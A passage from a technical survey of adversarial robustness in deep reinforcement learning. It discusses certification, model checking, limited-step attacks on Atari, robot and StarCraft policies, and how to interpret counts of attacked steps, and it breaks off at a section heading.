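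A simpler calculation than theirs shows why random errors help. Suppose the policy takes every available action with a probability of at least e at each step. Forcing one action can then make any particular course of events at most 1/e times as likely as before, because that action already had a probability of at least e. Forcing k actions can make it at most 1/eᵏ times as likely. If the policy fails with probability f without an attack, its failure probability with k attacked steps is therefore at most

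f/eᵏ

This holds even if the attacker reacts to events. Suppose e is 5 per cent and none of 10,000 test episodes ends in failure. Then f is at most 0.03 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the failure probability is at most 0.6 per cent with one attacked step and 12 per cent with two. With three, the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it gives no guarantee. If an attack counts as successful only when at least half of episodes fail, k* is therefore at least 3, even for forced-action attacks.

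The same calculation shows that if a few consecutive wrong actions are enough to cause failure, random errors will sometimes cause it without an attacker. With e at 20 per cent, the probability of five particular errors in a row is 0.03 per cent at any given point, but a 500-step episode has hundreds of points where they could start. A policy that makes enough random errors to get a strong certificate may therefore often fail without being attacked.

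### Certifying each action

Another approach is to prove that an attack cannot change the policy's action at a given step. Zhang and colleagues do this with convex relaxation, which replaces the curved parts of a network's calculation with simpler upper and lower limits. This gives lower and upper limits on each action's Q-value that hold for every false input within ε of the true one. If the chosen action's lower limit is above the upper limit of every other action, no perturbation within ε can change the choice.

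The *action certification rate* is the share of actions in an episode for which this proof succeeds. Zhang and colleagues measured it over 50 episodes in four Atari games, with an ℓ∞ bound of 1/255. The table gives their results for SA-DQN, which they trained to keep its actions stable, using the same convex limits. The attack in the table is PGD with ten gradient steps, applied throughout the episode.

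| Game | Return without an attack | Return under attack | Action certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

If the environment is deterministic and every action is certified, no number of attacked steps can change the episode. The policy takes its usual action at the first step, so it reaches the usual second state, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. In the Pong episodes that Zhang and colleagues tested, k* is therefore infinite for perturbations within this bound. In a game with random events, k* is also infinite for each sequence of events tested, but a new match could reach a state where the proof fails.

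A low certification rate doesn't prove that a policy is weak. Another version of SA-DQN, trained against PGD instead of with convex bounds, also kept a perfect return of 21 in Pong under attack, but its certification rate was zero. Either a stronger attack would have succeeded, or the bounds were too loose to prove that the policy was safe.

### What one uncertified state changes

One uncertified state removes the guarantee for the whole episode. If an attacker changes the action there, the policy may reach states that the tester never examined, and the certificates for the rest of the original episode no longer apply. In BankHeist, a certification rate of 98.4 per cent would leave about 16 uncertified states in an episode of 1,000 steps, and changing the action in just one of them could be enough to make the policy fail.

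The certificates can still make an exact search much smaller. An attacker limited to one step can change the episode only at one of the 16 uncertified states. With six available actions, there are 80 possible changes (16 × 5). In a deterministic simulator, a tester can play out all 80, and if none causes failure, k* is at least 2. To prove that k* is at least 3, the tester must do the same for the uncertified states in each of the 80 new episodes, which could take a few thousand more runs.

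This search gives a valid lower bound even if the certification method is too cautious, because loose limits only make the tester consider some actions that no attacker could cause.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the return lost to the best attacker, who may attack every step. The loss is at most α · D, where D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause in any state, measured as total variation distance, and

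α = 2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R

R is the largest possible reward at one step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, α is about 19,800R, but the highest possible return is only 100R. If rewards cannot be negative, the limit is informative only when no perturbation changes the action probabilities by more than about 0.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues use the result mainly as a reason to train policies whose actions change little under perturbation, and say that a certified return is not achievable for most reinforcement learning tasks. Policy smoothing partly avoids this difficulty because it measures the return directly and does not need every action to stay the same.

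For continuous actions, the convex bounds give a guaranteed maximum for how much an action can change at each step, but they don't show whether it changes. Even a small maximum doesn't determine how far the errors could add up over an episode.

A certificate is also of little use without the policy's normal return. Zhang and colleagues describe a task with three states in which the best ordinary policy has a discounted return of 100, but an attacker who misreports the state at every step reduces it to 0. A policy that chooses between the two actions at random gets 50 with or without the attack. Its k* is infinite for any failure threshold below 50, but only because it ignores its observations. Kumar and colleagues used Atari games that sometimes repeat the previous action at random, because a policy could otherwise memorise a winning sequence of moves, ignore its observations and be immune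 to every observation attack.

### Model checking small systems

In a small enough task, a computer can examine every state and every attack. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) does this for DQN policies in tasks with whole-number inputs. At every step, the attacker can change one chosen input, such as a taxi's fuel reading, by at most ε.

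For each state, the program lists the actions that the policy would choose under the allowed false inputs. It then builds a model in which the attacker can pick any of these actions. A model checker calculates the highest or lowest probability that the attacker can give to an event, such as a collision.

Let P be the probability of the event without an attack and P* the most extreme probability with one. Gross and colleagues call a policy (ε, α)-robust if

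|P* − P| ≤ α

The threshold α is the largest acceptable change in probability. If α = 0.05 and a robot normally collides in 1 per cent of episodes, no allowed attack may raise the collision rate above 6 per cent.

They compared the exact results with two attacks based on FGSM. One altered the same single input as the model checker, and the other could alter the whole observation. The table shows how much each method increased the probability of the event.

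| Task and event | Altered input | ε | Model checker | FGSM on one input | FGSM on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives on forever with a passenger | Job finished | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives on forever without a passenger | Job finished | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stock trader goes bankrupt | Selling price | 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
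| Robot hits an obstacle | Obstacle position | 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

In the first row, the stronger of the two FGSM attacks caused the failure in a quarter of episodes, while the best attack on the same input caused it in every episode. A tester who relied on FGSM would have greatly overestimated the policy's robustness.

The third row gives a proof that no attack on that input, however many steps it targets, can make the taxi drive on forever without a passenger, so k* is infinite for this failure condition. In the second row, even an attacker who can attack every step causes failure in only 44 per cent of episodes, so k* is infinite if failure has to occur in at least half of them.

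In the last row, FGSM on all inputs did slightly more damage than the attack the model checker had identified as best, because the model checker considered only changes to the obstacle's position. Its guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who can also change other inputs.

Gross and colleagues do not limit the number of attacked steps. One can find k* by including the number of remaining attacks in each state of the model, as in the exact calculation of the damage curve.

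Memory limits this approach. The calculations in the table took between 9 and 65 seconds on a computer with 16 GB of memory, but the tasks were tiny. The taxi held at most ten units of fuel and had only two jobs to do. Gross and colleagues used a version of Freeway with fewer pixels and the player fixed in the middle column. A robustness check also has to model every action an attacker could cause, so it runs out of memory sooner than a check of one particular attack. Tracking budgets from 0 to 10 would require up to 11 copies of each state.

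## Limited attacks on agent teams, world models and policies trained under attack

Most of the policies so far learned without an attacker. Training can also include attacks, so that the policy learns to act well on false observations or to recover from wrong actions. This often raises the return under attack, but it may not raise k*. To find out, a tester could train one policy with attacks and another without, then attack each at more and more steps until it fails. The experiments below cover parts of this comparison.

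### Intermittent attacks during training

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked DQN policies for Breakout and Pong during training. Once the return was close to its highest level, the attacker began perturbing each observation with probability p, using FGSM with a per-step bound of 0.004.

When p was 0.2 or 0.4, the return fell to a minimum and then recovered, but when p was 0.8 or 1, it did not recover before the experiment ended. This happened in both games, whether the policy explored by taking occasional random actions or by adding noise to its network's weights (NoisyNet).

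Behzadan and Munir attribute the delay before recovery to how DQN learns. It stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, so attacked observations have little influence until the store contains enough of them. This doesn't explain why the policies failed to recover at p = 0.8, because a higher p fills the store with attacked observations sooner. One possible reason is that only one observation in five was clean at that setting. The attacker also computed each perturbation from the network's current weights, so the attacks kept changing as the policy learned.

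Without attacks, the policies trained at 0.2 and 0.4 played almost as well as the original policy, while those trained at 0.8 and 1 played much worse. Behzadan and Munir then attacked every observation, again using FGSM with the same bound. The policies trained under attack were more robust than the normally trained ones, and those that had explored with random actions did better than the NoisyNet ones.

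The attack rate in this test was always 100 per cent, so the results do not show whether training raised k*. Suppose that, for each of two Breakout policies, the fewest well-timed attacked steps that make it lose a life is three. Both then have a k* of 3, but the one that resists more of the other perturbations will score higher under constant attack. The policies trained under attack may also have learned to resist FGSM in particular, and a stronger attack could reduce their advantage.

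The tests of SA-DQN described earlier also attacked every step, so they show how many attacked steps the policy can withstand only where a proof covers every action. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* tests its final policies at six perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.2. Such results show how large a perturbation the policies can withstand, but not how many attacked steps.

The best amount of attack during training seems to depend on the task. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) trained simulated robots on a mixture of attacked and ordinary experience. It kept the adversary active throughout for HalfCheetah, but used an equal mixture for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Gradually changing the proportion during training made the policies more robust, particularly for Ant. Fan and colleagues note that attacking only some steps also makes it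 faster to train a defended policy, because fewer perturbations have to be computed.

### An attack on a team and its helpers

An attacker can disturb several agents in a team at the same step. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studies such attacks in battles from the computer game StarCraft II. Each unit, such as a marine, is an agent with its own policy and observes only its surroundings. The team wins if it destroys all enemy units before time runs out.

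Most of their experiments used QMIX, a training method that combines the agents' individual Q-values into a single value for the team, Q_tot. The Wolfpack attack forces actions that make Q_tot as low as possible. It works as follows:

1. A planner estimates how much an attack would lower Q_tot over four steps if it started now or at any of the next 19 steps. The more harmful the current step is compared with the others, the more likely the attack is to start now.
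2. The attacker picks one agent at random and forces its worst action.
3. The attacker calculates how a learning update in response to this loss would change the other agents' Q-values. It selects the m agents whose preferences among actions would change most.
4. At each of the next three steps, the attacker forces the worst actions of all m agents.

Step 3 is meant to select the agents that would come to the victim's aid. This is an indirect estimate, because the policies don't learn during the test. In one battle, however, the selection looked sensible. It included a medical unit trying to heal the victim, a unit protecting the victim and two units fighting the enemies targeting it.

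The planner is a neural network trained on recorded battles to predict later states and observations. Running it at every step of a test would be slow, so a second network predicts the drop in Q_tot directly.

In the tests, the attacker can make one or two Wolfpack attacks per battle, which limits it to four or eight attacked steps. Lee and colleagues built on a model of capped attacks from *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The attacker in this model is given the number of attacks it has left, unlike the trained adversaries in CartPole and Pong.

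The harm often comes after the attack has ended. In a battle between two teams of eight marines, the attacker targeted one marine at step 5, then at steps 6 to 8 targeted healthier marines that could have drawn enemy fire to protect the first. The first marine died between steps 10 and 19, and its team later lost.

### Why a team needs two counts

An *agent-step* is one agent under attack at one time step. If the attacker disturbs n_t agents at step t, the episode has Σ n_t agent-steps, while the number of attacked steps is the number of steps with n_t > 0. A Wolfpack attack therefore takes four attacked steps but 1 + 3m agent-steps.

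Lee and colleagues compared their attack with EGA, the evolved attackers of Yuan and colleagues, which target one agent at a time. They capped both attacks at the same number of attacked steps. The table shows how often ordinary QMIX teams won under each attack. Without an attack, these teams won at least 97 per cent of their battles.

| Battle | Attacked steps | Agent-steps, EGA | Agent-steps, Wolfpack | Win rate, EGA | Win rate, Wolfpack |
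|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 5 (2s3z) | 8 | 8 | 14 | 54% | 40% |
| 8 against 8 (8m) | 4 | 4 | 10 | 71% | 11% |
| 9 against 9 (1c3s5z) | 8 | 8 | 26 | 83% | 59% |
| 10 against 10 (MMM) | 8 | 8 | 26 | 71% | 10% |

The step and agent-step figures are upper limits, because a battle may end before the attacker has used the whole budget. The table leaves out two battles between teams of three, for which the paper gives conflicting caps of four and eight attacked steps.

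The Wolfpack attack did more harm in all four battles, but it also used up to 3.25 times as many agent-steps. In a fairer comparison, Lee and colleagues kept the number of follow-up agents the same but chose both the agents and the steps at random. The random version did less harm than the full method in 8m and MMM, so the choice of agents and steps explains at least part of the attack's strength.

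Counting agent-steps can't replace counting attacked steps, however, because attacks with the same number of agent-steps can differ in how many agents they reach at once and how long they last. Suppose three guards watch a door, and the team fails if all of them look away at once. The attacker needs three agent-steps, all in the same time step. If another team fails when one particular guard looks away for three steps in a row, the attacker also needs three agent-steps, but spread over three time steps.

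The two counts also give different attack rates. One of the attacks in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alters the observation of one randomly chosen agent at every step. In a team of ten, it attacks 100 per cent of steps but only 10 per cent of agent-steps.

### Teams trained against limited attacks

Lee and colleagues also trained teams against the Wolfpack attack, a method they call WALL. They compared these teams with ordinary teams, teams trained against random attacks, and teams trained with ROMANCE, Yuan and colleagues' method, which uses EGA attackers. The table gives average win rates over all six battles, with five training runs per method.

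| Training | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Against random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

All three kinds of training under attack made teams more robust to every attack in the table. WALL teams did best, even against attacks that the other teams had trained for, and their training did not reduce their performance when there was no attack. With two other training methods, VDN and QPLEX, the Wolfpack attack reduced ordinary teams' win rates to 44 and 33 per cent, while WALL teams won 91 and 93 per cent.

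In the battle of eight marines described above, a team trained with WALL won even though the attacker disturbed the same helpers. The team had learned to compensate for wrong actions it could not prevent. The other marines spread out to disperse the enemy's fire, and healthy ones moved forward to shield the first victim.

These results come closest, among these studies, to evidence that training raises the number of attacked steps needed. If a team fails when it wins fewer than half of its battles, four attacked steps were enough in 8m to make ordinary teams fail, since they won 11 per cent on average. WALL teams won 84 per cent with the same cap. The Wolfpack attacker would therefore need more than four attacked steps to make a typical WALL team fail, but a better attacker might still succeed with four.

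The test also doesn't show how many more attacked steps the Wolfpack attacker would need to make the WALL teams fail. In the four battles with clear caps, these teams trained with more attacked steps than they faced in the test: 8 instead of 4 in 8m, 12 instead of 8 in 2s3z, and 16 instead of 8 in the other two. To find where they fail, a tester would have to raise the test cap, ideally beyond the number used in training.

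The size of WALL's advantage over other training methods is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues tuned the number, length and breadth of attacks for training WALL, but used the published settings for the other methods. Similar tuning might have improved the other methods.

As in the DQN experiments, attacking too much during training could prevent learning. In 8m, two Wolfpack attacks per battle gave the most robust teams, while larger numbers made it hard to learn any defence. Using four follow-up agents instead of three also made the results worse. In MMM, four attacks per battle worked best. Always attacking the most critical steps made the teams less robust to attacks at other times.

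### Attack frequency in robots and world models

A periodic attack makes it easy to vary the number of attacked steps. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark library, compared attacks every 50 and every 100 steps on PPO policies for Ant, and the more frequent attack lowered the reward more. These intervals give 20 and 10 attacked steps in a 1,000-step episode, so the comparison covers attack rates of only 2 and 1 per cent.

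Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of frequencies in *ARB4WM*. Their four world-model policies, all variants of a design called Dreamer, control simulated bodies using camera images. Each policy combines the latest image with a prediction from its memory to update its internal state.

The table shows results for four control tasks, averaged over the four policies. The DCA attack is designed to make the state inferred from the image differ from the state predicted from memory. The score, which is at most 1, is the average return over ℓ∞ bounds from 0 to 0.12. The return without an attack has one-sixth of the weight in each score, so even a very strong attack would not reduce the score to zero.

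| Images under attack | Attack rate | Score under DCA | Score with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| First half of the episode | 50% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Every second image | 50% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Second half of the episode | 50% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Every fourth image | 25% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth image | 17% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Attacking every second image did substantial harm, but attacking every fourth did hardly more harm than random noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clean images can partly correct the internal state if enough of them arrive between attacks.

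The number of clean images a policy needs depends on the attack. Another attack in the same study lowers the policy's estimate of the state value. When it altered every fourth image, two of the policies, R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE, scored about 0.89, compared with 0.95 under random noise. The apparent threshold between attacking every second and every fourth image is therefore partly specific to DCA.

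Among the three patterns that attack half of the images, the most harmful attacks the first half of the episode. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that early errors remain in the policy's memory and affect its decisions after the attack stops. But an early attack can also leave the body in a bad position, such as lying on the ground, and even a policy without memory would lose reward while recovering. An attack in the second half leaves less time for such losses.

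A further test could separate the two effects. During the attack, a second copy of the policy would receive the clean images but would not control the body. When the attack stopped, the tester would replace the attacked policy's internal state with the copy's and leave the body where it was. If the return then recovered faster than without the replacement, errors in memory caused part of the loss.

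## What a low or high count shows about a policy

Suppose three attacked steps are enough to make a driving policy crash. It seems to follow that the policy is fragile, but that conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- The policy would not have crashed without the attack.
- Another policy for the same task could have withstood three attacked steps.
- The attacker in the test had only powers that a real attacker could have.
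- A policy that fails after a few well-chosen disturbances also fails easily in ordinary use.

Any of these can be false. A high count can mislead as well, usually because the attacker was weak.

### Failures without an attacker

In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) attacked controllers for a pendulum, CartPole and Quadrotor2D, a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. At each attacked step, their attacker blocks the signal from the controller to the motors, which keep applying the last action they received. For each task, they tested three policies trained with reinforcement learning and a classical controller, LQR, which computes each action with a fixed linear formula.

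One of the trained CartPole policies let the pole fall in 31 per cent of episodes without any attack. A trained attacker made it fail in every episode, using eight blocked steps on average. The attack therefore raised the failure rate by only 69 percentage points, which a reader cannot tell from the count of eight alone.

### How much of the count belongs to the task

If one wrong action is fatal in some state, every policy that enters that state has a forced-action count of 1. Training can change this only by teaching the policy to avoid the state.

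Even avoiding the state may raise k* less than expected. Suppose a car can take a mountain road, where one wrong turn of the wheel sends it over a cliff, or a valley road, where a crash takes four wrong turns. A policy that chooses the mountain road has a k* of 1. Choosing the valley road raises k* only to 2, because an attacker needs one attacked step at the junction to send the car up the mountain and one more to send it over the cliff.

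For some tasks, the dynamics also set a lower limit on the count. Haroon and colleagues use a number V that measures how far the system is from balance. It is V₀ at the start and V_crit at the edge of the safe region. If each step without a fresh signal can multiply V by at most G², the attacker has to block at least

N ≥ log(V_crit/V₀) / (2 log G)

steps. For the pendulum, G is 1.22 and log(V_crit/V₀) is 3.29, which gives 8.3, or nine whole steps. The limit applies to any controller that reduces V whenever its signal gets through. The table compares it with two attacks on LQR, each measured by the number of blocked steps that covers 95 per cent of episodes.

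| Task | Lower limit | Blocking from the first step without a pause | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9 | 30 | 34 |
| CartPole | 3 | 30 | 35 |
| Quadrotor2D | 5 | more than 80 | 31 |

The limit is a rough guide for the simulated task rather than a guarantee, because it treats the dynamics as linear and assumes that the motors hold the action suited to perfect balance. It also uses the average V₀, so an episode that starts closer to the edge could fail sooner. A policy whose count is close to this limit is about as weak as the task allows. The resilience that Neider and colleagues compute is the upper limit, the highest count any policy could reach.

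When several policies are tested on the same task from the same start states, the task can't explain a difference in their counts. In CartPole, the trained attackers blocked an average of 22 steps to make LQR fail, but 10 for one of the trained policies. Neither controller ever failed without an attack, so the difference must come from the controllers or from how well each attacker learned.

The policy's own timing probably explains much of its low count. It waits 0.32 seconds on average before sending a new action, while LQR sends one every 0.04 seconds. In one episode, the attacker did nothing for about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted under the policy's old action, then blocked the signal until the pole fell. The drift contributed to the failure without adding to the count of attacked steps.

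### Comparing forced actions with false observations

A forced-action count and an observation count for the same policy separate two kinds of weakness. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng et al., 2021) explains why by noting that every attack on observations or actions in effect replaces the victim policy π with another policy, π_h. The return lost under π_h depends only on the environment, while the policies an observation attacker can produce depend on the network and on ε.

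The following invented counts for four policies on one task show how to read the two numbers together.

| Forced-action count | Observation count | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | The policy passes close to failure, and false inputs easily mislead it |
| 2 | 40 | The policy passes close to failure, but its network resists most false inputs |
| 12 | 13 | The policy tolerates many wrong actions, but false inputs easily mislead it |
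| 12 | None found | The policy tolerates many wrong actions, and no tested attack misled it often enough |

Training on false observations could help the third policy. The second policy needs a safer route or better protection for its motors, because its network is already hard to mislead.

### An attacker who changes neither inputs nor actions

Real attackers often can't alter a camera image or a motor signal, but they can still do harm. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker that controls only an opponent in simulated two-player games between robots. In one game, the victim is a runner that has to get past a blocker. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent.

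In an attack by Gleave and colleagues, the blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions. The runner lost 86 per cent of games against it, compared with 47 per cent against a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games against the same attacker. The attacker had therefore won by affecting what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way. Hiding the position was not a good defence overall, because the runner then lost 78 per cent of games to the normal blocker.

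This attack uses no attacked steps under the definition of k*, because the runner received true observations and the environment carried out the actions the runner chose. A high k* therefore does not show that a policy can withstand such an opponent. The attack also took little training, since the blocker trained for less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner had.

Gleave and colleagues compared the trained attacker with an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move. Both of these won less than 1 per cent of games against the runner, so unusual behaviour alone doesn't explain the runner's losses to the trained attacker. In a penalty shootout, however, they won 30 to 50 per cent of games. Someone who tested only the trained attacker in the shootout would have credited it with many wins that a motionless robot could also achieve.

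Training the victim further against the attacker protected it from that attacker, but repeating the attack method produced a new attacker that beat the victim. Gleave and colleagues studied games with a winner and a loser because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task such as driving. A driver who crosses on a green light relies on the other cars to stop, so a low count in driving may reflect the rules of the road.

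### Attackers and accidents

When the concern is faulty sensors or motors rather than attackers, k* can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose two policies each run for 500 steps, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a fault at every step. Policy A has one critical step where a fault makes it fail, and it recovers from faults at all other steps. Policy B fails after any four faults. Policy B has the higher k*, 4 against 1, but it fails in about 74 per cent of runs, while Policy A fails in 1 per cent.

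| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| k* | 1 | 4 |
| Failures with at most three well-chosen attacked steps | 100% | 0% |
| Failures with random faults | 1% | 74% |

Policy B is the better choice against an attacker limited to three steps, and policy A is far better against random faults.

Grushin and colleagues measure how well a policy tolerates accidents by its *safety margin*, the largest number of consecutive random actions, starting at a given moment, that keeps the expected loss of return within a chosen limit. The margin is 0 if the expected loss from a single random action exceeds that limit. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a shorter account of the method, instead defines the margin as the largest number of random actions for which the chance of exceeding the limit stays below 5 per cent.

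A safety margin is usually larger than the number of well-chosen wrong actions that would do the same harm, because random actions are often harmless. The margin also applies to only one moment in the episode, while for k* the attacker can wait for the best moment.

Because policies are imperfect, the expected loss can fall as the number of random actions rises. Grushin and colleagues therefore require the expected loss to stay within the tolerance for every smaller number of random actions too.

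### High counts from weak attackers

A policy that survives many attacked steps may only have faced a weak attacker. In 2021, Sun and colleagues introduced PA-AD, an attack that lowered the returns of policies that had seemed robust. At each step, one part of PA-AD, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the policy's action. Another part calculates the perturbation within ε that pushes the action furthest in that direction. If both parts work perfectly, PA-AD is the strongest possible observation attack for that ε.

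The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, at one value of ε. SA-RL is an older attack that learns the whole perturbation directly. The last three policies all received some form of robust training.

| Policy | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
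| ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,366 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,496 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Random noise did not visibly harm the three robust policies. ATLA-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO look equally robust under SA-RL, but under PA-AD, PA-ATLA-PPO keeps more than half of its return while ATLA-PPO keeps almost none. PA-ATLA-PPO was trained against PA-AD, so a different kind of attack might lower its return further. This happened on Hopper, where SA-RL reduced PA-ATLA-PPO's return to 1,529, compared with 2,521 under PA-AD.

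These attacks disturb every step, so they can show whether a finite count exists but not what it is. Sun and colleagues attacked an ordinary DQN policy for Pong with an ε of 0.0002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. PA-AD reduced its return to −21, so the count is finite. SA-RL left the return at 20, which on its own would suggest that no number of attacked steps could make the policy lose a match. In theory both can find the best attack, but SA-RL has to learn a value for every pixel, while PA-AD only has to choose among the game's actions. Even an older attack that simply discourages the best action at each step reduced the return to −10.

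Weak attackers can also change how policies rank. Haroon and colleagues ran three attackers against each drone controller. The first blocked the signal in regular bursts, the second blocked it whenever a one-step prediction showed the drone moving further from balance, and the third was trained. The table gives the average number of blocked steps in episodes that ended in a crash.

| Drone controller | Regular bursts | One-step prediction | Trained attacker | Lowest |
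|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 50 | 52 | 19 | 19 |
| Trained policy 1 | 15 | 39 | 27 | 15 |
| Trained policy 2 | 16 | 46 | 31 | 16 |
| Trained policy 3 | 23 | 46 | 16 | 16 |

LQR seems more than three times as robust as policy 1 against regular bursts, but less robust against the trained attacker. The four policies' lowest counts are close together, so the tests give little reason to prefer any of them. These counts are also uncertain. For policy 1, the standard deviation across three trained attackers was about 22 steps, nearly as large as the average of 27.

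Averages over successful attacks can be especially misleading. In the pendulum task, regular bursts of blocked signal made LQR fail in only 3 per cent of episodes, while the three trained policies failed in all of them. When LQR did fail, it took an average of 1.4 seconds of blocked signal, compared with between 1.5 and 2.6 seconds for the trained policies, so the averages alone make LQR look like the weakest of the four.

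### Hidden gradients, limited access and a small ε

An attack that follows the network's gradient may fail because the gradient is hard to use. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning resisted PGD much better than classifiers trained in the usual way, partly because their gradients were smaller and unstable in direction. The paper recommends adding adversarial training so that the classifier also resists perturbations computed on other networks. The experiments cover single images, so they suggest that policies may have the same problem but don't prove it.

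A tester can check for this problem by also running attacks that don't use the victim's gradient, such as a genetic search or perturbations computed on a substitute policy. An attacker with white-box access can do everything that one with black-box access can, so if the black-box attack succeeds with fewer attacked steps, the white-box attack did not find the smallest number of steps.

A policy can also look robust because the attacker has limited access to it, as happened with the Seaquest policy that Yu and colleagues attacked. A strict failure condition raises the count too, since losing a Pong match takes more attacked steps than losing one point.

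A policy's count can be infinite at one ε and finite at a larger one. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) tests SA-DQN policies for Pong at three increasing values of ε. For one policy, every action was proven robust at the smallest ε. At the middle ε, none was, but the policy still scored 21 under a PGD attack. Its score fell to −19.6 at the largest ε. A policy trained differently scored −19.4 at the middle ε.

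### Natural changes that worst-case tests leave out

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that tests with tiny, specially designed perturbations miss a policy's sensitivity to simple changes in the image. She changed brightness and contrast, blurred, rotated and shifted the image, altered its perspective and added compression artefacts. None of these changes requires knowledge of the policy. She applied them in five Atari games and measured their impact as

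impact = (normal return − return with the change) / (normal return − lowest possible return)

An impact of 1 means total collapse. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, compared with 0.982 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. In JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the attack. Many of the simple changes also altered the image less than the attack did, according to a measure designed to match human perception.

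Korkmaz claims that ordinary policies are more robust than policies trained to resist attacks, but her results for BankHeist, averaged over ten runs, don't clearly support this. RADIAL and SA-DDQN are both training methods meant to keep a policy's actions stable under small perturbations.

| Change to the image | Ordinary policy | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
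| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift by one pixel in each direction | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At these settings, nearly every change ruins all three policies. The one large difference favours SA-DDQN, which blur hardly affected.

Her main evidence is a further test in which she varied the strength of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the adversarially trained policy collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. This is good evidence that robust training can make a policy more sensitive to some changes. Ordinary policies still collapse under attacks that SA-DQN withstands, so the test doesn't show that they are more robust in general.

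The brightness result is also consistent with the certificates for SA-DQN. Those certificates covered changes of up to one brightness level, and the changes here were 3 to 20 levels if the pixel values run from 0 to 255, as is usual. Even shifting the image by one pixel, which is barely visible, can exceed the bound because it can turn a black pixel white.

Korkmaz repeats the claim in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), writing that certified adversarial training limits a policy's ability to generalise. No other researchers appear to have published a reply to it.

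Her changes affected every image in the episode, as a tilted camera would, so they don't give a count of attacked steps. A tester could get one by limiting the tilt or blur to short windows of consecutive steps.

### Damage curves that cross

Even with a perfect attacker, the count doesn't always give a single ranking of two policies. In this invented example, both policies have a normal return of 100.

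| Attacked steps allowed | Lowest return, policy C | Lowest return, policy D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 95 |
| 2 | 55 | 90 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 45 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 |

If failure means a return below 70, k* is 1 for policy C and 3 for policy D. If failure means a return below 50, k* is 4 for C and still 3 for D, so the ranking reverses. The ranking in a fixed-budget test also depends on the budget chosen, since D has the higher return with two attacked steps and C has the higher return with three.

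Whether C or D has the higher average return depends on the range of budgets averaged. Over budgets from 0 to 3, the average is 66 for C and 79 for D, but over budgets from 0 to 5 it is 58 for C and 54 for D. The choice between them depends on how many steps a real attacker could disturb and how much loss is acceptable.

Rankings may also change with ε. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* reports that RADIAL-DQN did well in Atari games at small bounds but failed at large ones. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) conjectures that RADIAL-DQN could overtake the paper's own method, CAR-DQN, as ε grows, because RADIAL-DQN penalises instability more strongly. However, CAR-DQN stayed ahead when both methods were trained with larger bounds.

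### What a usable report states

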